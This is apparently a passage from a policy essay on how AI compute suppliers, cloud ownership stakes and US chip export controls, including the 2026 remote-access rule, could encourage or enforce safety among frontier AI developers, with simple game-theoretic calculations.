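These results are a weak guide to the influence of real suppliers. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's earnings by its number of neighbours, scale-free networks behaved much like populations of equals. Hubs in the model are influential because their total earnings are large and other players copy whoever earns the most. Nvidia has influence over developers because they need its chips, and they are unlikely to copy how carefully it trains models just because it is rich.

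### One safeguard in two groups

Overlapping ties could still make safety more worthwhile for a player that weighs expected benefits against costs. Suppose a safeguard costs 10% of a player's endowment, missing the target brings a 50% risk of losing everything, and the player has a 15% chance of being pivotal. In one group, the safeguard is worth 7.5% of the endowment (0.5 × 0.15), less than it costs. If it also counts in a second group, where the player has another endowment of the same size at stake and faces the same odds, it is worth 15%, and the player should pay for it.

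A cloud provider could pay once for a system that checks its customers and use it for all of them, so each additional contract that the system protects would make it more worthwhile.

But the second group adds less if both groups guard against the same total loss, because the player can suffer that loss only once. The table assumes an endowment of 100. Where there are two thresholds, it also assumes a single 50% chance of catastrophe if either group misses its threshold.

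| What the safeguard protects | Expected gain, at a cost of 10 |
|---|---|
| One endowment in one group | 7.5 |
| Separate endowments in two groups | 15 |
| One endowment, with two agreements about the same threshold | 7.5 |
| One endowment and two thresholds, where each group has a 10% chance of failing whatever the player does | 12.4 |
| One endowment and two thresholds, where each group has a 35% chance of failing whatever the player does | 8.6 |

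If two agreements concern the same threshold, the second gives the player nothing more to save. If the thresholds differ, the safeguard helps only if neither group fails for some other reason. In the last row, the player's cooperation raises the chance that both groups succeed from 25% to 42.25%. Half of that increase, multiplied by the endowment, is 8.6, which is less than the cost. Separate agreements have the same problem when one group's disaster affects everyone.

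Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Solving the collective-risk social dilemma with risky assets*, modelled a game in which each player belongs to five overlapping groups, pays the cost of cooperating in each and divides a further asset among them. Players with more assets at stake cooperated more. When the risk was high, players cooperated most if they spread the asset equally. Those who moved it towards groups that had recently succeeded cooperated less, probably because they had less to lose in the groups that were failing. A company cannot move its assets out of reach of a worldwide catastrophe, but it can move them away from smaller dangers, for example by dropping a customer that might bring lawsuits.

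A supplier with many contracts has good reason to prevent separate accidents at its customers, but those contracts add much less to its reason to prevent a catastrophe that would destroy its whole business.

### Who supplies and owns whom

Heim, Fist and colleagues noted in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that leading AI developers either ran their own data centres or had close partnerships with the largest cloud companies. OpenAI worked with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. The table adds the main financial ties the companies had announced or disclosed by the end of 2025.

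| Developer | Main sources of computing power | Suppliers' stakes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft's cloud and Nvidia's chips, with AMD's chips to follow | Microsoft held about 27% in October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Amazon's and Google's clouds, and later Microsoft's | Amazon had invested $8 billion by late 2024, and Google held about 14% in early 2025. In November 2025, Nvidia promised up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion |
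| Google DeepMind | Google's own chips and data centres | Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns it |
| Meta | Largely its own data centres | None comparable |

Later share issues, including Anthropic's flotation in November 2026, will have changed the percentages. Developers can also own part of their suppliers. AMD's 2025 contract with OpenAI lets OpenAI acquire up to about a tenth of AMD if it installs enough of AMD's chips. In China, Alibaba is both a developer and a large cloud provider.

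Many developers depend on Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but a developer can replace any one of them with some difficulty. Companies further up the supply chain are harder to replace. A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's still depends on TSMC, which makes all three companies' chips, and TSMC depends on ASML's machines. The governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands therefore have some control over nearly every frontier developer.

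The United States has the most control, because its export rules also cover some products made abroad with American technology. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, extended this approach in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

The suppliers that are hardest to replace are also the least able to single out a reckless developer. ASML doesn't know which AI models its chipmaking machines will eventually support, and refusing to sell a machine would affect the supply of chips only later. A cloud provider can cut off a single customer immediately, but that customer may be able to switch to another provider.

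Owning shares in several rivals could make a supplier prefer a slower race. In the two-developer example from the first section, with an expected loss of 2 each, the developers earn 20 together if both pace and 16 if either or both race. A supplier that owns 10% of each gets 2 if both pace and 1.6 otherwise, because its return depends on their combined earnings, not on how those are split. But the supplier prefers a race if racing adds more than 0.4 to its profits from selling chips. A minority shareholder usually can't set a developer's pace, and one that tried to slow two competitors at once could expect an antitrust case.

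### What suppliers can see and refuse

Heim and colleagues proposed that companies providing computing power should protect models from theft, keep records of large-scale use, verify what customers claim and deny computing power to those who break the rules. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities and block illegal payments.

The table summarises what the researchers thought a provider could find out in 2024.

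| What a regulator might ask | Whether a provider could answer |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Probably, with rigorous checks on large customers |
| Is the customer training a large model or running one for users? | Probably, for large jobs |
| How much computing has a job used? | Yes, by measuring chip activity, data traffic or power use |
| Which data did the customer train on, and which safety tests did it run? | Not without seeing the customer's code or data |

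Compute providers can help enforce a limit on the size of training runs much more easily than a rule about safeguards. Confidential computing may help with rules about safeguards, because it uses special hardware that lets a customer prove one fact about a job, such as the result of a safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had yet fully tested it for this purpose. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, points to a conflict between providers' promises of confidentiality and any government demand that they inspect more than usage records.

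The purpose of a computing job is also hard to establish. Gan notes that safety research is difficult to tell apart from capability research, and Anthropic describes its computing power as a single pool that it can move between research, model development and customers. Gan also cites the 2026 accounts of one frontier laboratory, which show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If the other 27% went to customers, the laboratory could respond to a one-quarter cut in its computing by serving fewer customers. It would lose revenue but could continue all its research, so a supplier that wanted to slow the research would have to restrict the computing used for it directly.

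A compute supplier can still act much earlier than a court. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers could withhold a training-scale cluster until the developer proved it had notified the government. A developer that loses its cluster cannot finish its training run, a far larger penalty than California's maximum fine of $1 million.

A common supplier could be especially useful in the weakest-link case. If each of six developers independently has a 90% chance of keeping to an agreement, there is only a 53% chance that all six will. If all six depend on one supplier that would detect and stop any violation, the outcome depends on that supplier alone. With two interchangeable suppliers, both must be willing to refuse a violator.

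Developers can also get around the checks by splitting a job among several providers, each of which sees only a part. Providers would have to share information to detect this. Google and Meta don't need an outside provider, so Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover computing that a company supplies to itself. The company would then be reporting on its own conduct, so an outside auditor would have to check the reports.

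A cloud company that competes with its customers has a different conflict of interest. Google sells computing power to Anthropic while developing rival models. It could learn about a competitor's plans from the size and timing of that company's computing jobs, or cite safety as a reason to slow the company down. A rule that an independent regulator applied to all providers would make both harder.

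### What governments have adopted

American policy has moved towards checking who uses advanced chips and away from asking how safely they use them.

| Proposed role for suppliers | Closest federal measure | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs | A 2023 executive order that covered foreign customers | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Give large clusters to buyers that accept safety and security measures | The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 | The government never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026 |
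| Check customers and refuse some of them | Export controls, including a rule on remote access | The remote-access rule took effect in November 2026 |
| Cut off any developer that breaks safety rules | None of these measures | |

The 2023 order would have made cloud providers report foreign customers that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend such checks to American developers, because a domestic model can be just as dangerous. The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to rewarding safety. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), the rule aimed to give the most advanced American models and large clusters to companies and countries that would accept certain safety and security measures.

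Export controls on advanced chips have lasted longer, though their strictness has varied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced them in October 2022 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The controls also give chip factories a role in checking compliance, because BIS presumes that certain advanced chips need a licence unless, for example, it has approved their designer. BIS revised the details of that presumption in April 2026 (BIS, 2026).

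The Trump administration approved sales of some advanced chips to mainland China in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain exports to China with case-by-case review. Conditions published in the Federal Register limited shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Buyers also had to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

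Chinese companies also rented chips that they could not legally buy by using suppliers in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In November 2026, Nvidia tried to limit this practice by telling data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator could meet that condition and still rent almost half of its capacity to Chinese customers.

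BIS released a much stricter rule later that month. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

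At that limit, a customer working with 16-bit numbers could perform at most 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and would need more than four years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in the 2023 order even if every chip ran at full speed. That would prevent frontier training at one site. The limit applies to a single data centre or a set of linked ones, so a customer might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. This would be of limited use for one large training run, but could be enough for experiments or for serving users.

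Suppliers and data centres now have to investigate more than their direct customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to companies that train or supply models for a restricted company. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers access to the information they need.

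The rule turns private companies into record keepers, verifiers and enforcers, much as Heim and colleagues proposed. But it restricts customers mainly by nationality. Even a careful Chinese developer needs an exception, while a reckless American one does not. Under the enforcement condition, a penalty encourages cooperation only if defecting makes the penalty more likely. Restrictions that don't depend on a developer's behavior may limit what it can build, but they give it no reason to build more safely.

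### Why a supplier might keep selling

If a developer isn't subject to these controls, the supplier would have to be the one to refuse the sale, even though it profits from it. Suppose a supplier's business is worth 100, one reckless developer's orders account for 15 of that, and a catastrophe would destroy it all. Refusing the orders is worthwhile for the supplier only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 15 percentage points. If there is an 80% chance that a competitor will fill the orders instead, the refusal has only a 20% chance of stopping the developer, so stopping the developer would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 75 points for the refusal to be worthwhile.

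The supplier may also expect to survive. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged infrastructure providers the least vulnerable group. A supplier that expected to lose only half its business would need a reduction twice as large in either case.

Suppliers could jointly refuse to sell to developers that fail an audit, but such a boycott might break antitrust law. A government rule against these sales avoids that problem and also prevents any competitor within its reach from legally filling the order. None of the four layers of control in the White House Accord, which Nvidia signed, limits what suppliers can sell to developers that fail an audit. Such a limit would give the audits a consequence they currently lack.

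Governments have commercial motives too. Mondaq describes the Trump administration as balancing security against its wish for American companies to keep a dominant share of the world market. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of a split within the government.

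The law firm also questions its legal basis. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover computing power provided as a service, and had supported a bill to expand its authority. The agency now maintains that renting such power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review. If a court disagreed, suppliers might no longer have to refuse these customers, and might not be legally protected if they did.

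### Ways around a refusal

Customers that expect a supplier to refuse them have reason to prepare. Google already designs its own AI chips, and Huawei offers Chinese developers an alternative to Nvidia. A developer can also stockpile chips, since a seller can't easily disable hardware it has delivered. Some developers might buy smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware reports continuing claims of black-market sales and the discovery of advanced Nvidia chips in a data centre used by China Telecom.

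Congress has considered measures against several of these routes. In 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed three bills, according to Mondaq:

- The AI Overwatch Act would write export controls on advanced chips into law.
- The Chip Security Act would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported chips.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to match American controls on chip-making equipment, or face American controls that applied to their companies.

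The Senate included versions of all three in its annual defence bill. Location tracking could also help inspectors under an agreement between states, because a list of chips is useful only if the chips stay where their owners said they were.

More efficient algorithms weaken any limit based only on computing power. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given capability halves every year. After three years, a developer that stayed within 10²⁶ operations could build a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁶ at the start. Regulators could lower the limit each year to compensate, but it would then cover more developers and more ordinary uses of AI. Suppliers might have to examine thousands of smaller training runs instead of a handful of enormous ones.

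### How chip controls affect rivalry

Chip controls can make an agreement between the United States and China easier to sustain. In Gan's model of a joint pause, a follower takes longer to catch up if it has fewer chips than the leader, so inspectors have more time to detect cheating.

The same controls can make the follower less willing to agree. If the Chinese government expects the restrictions to be permanent, it has little reason to accept limits on AI in return for goodwill, and a strong reason to develop its own chip industry. If it succeeds, the United States loses its influence over China's chip supply and some of its knowledge of where the chips are.

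Other countries face pressure from both sides. The remote-access rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department could respond to evasion with import restrictions, and that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. Those disclosures could also be useful for a safety agreement, because they help locate computing power outside the two main rivals.

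Controls could support cooperation more directly if a country could earn access to chips through its conduct. Washington attached conditions to chip sale licences in January 2026, and it could also require buyers to report large training runs or allow inspections of the data centres that received the chips. China would have to trust the United States to honour the agreement, which is harder after several policy reversals in two years.

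The United States has already used export controls to bargain over issues other than AI development. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China eased its controls on rare earths, and neither country had to limit its development of AI.
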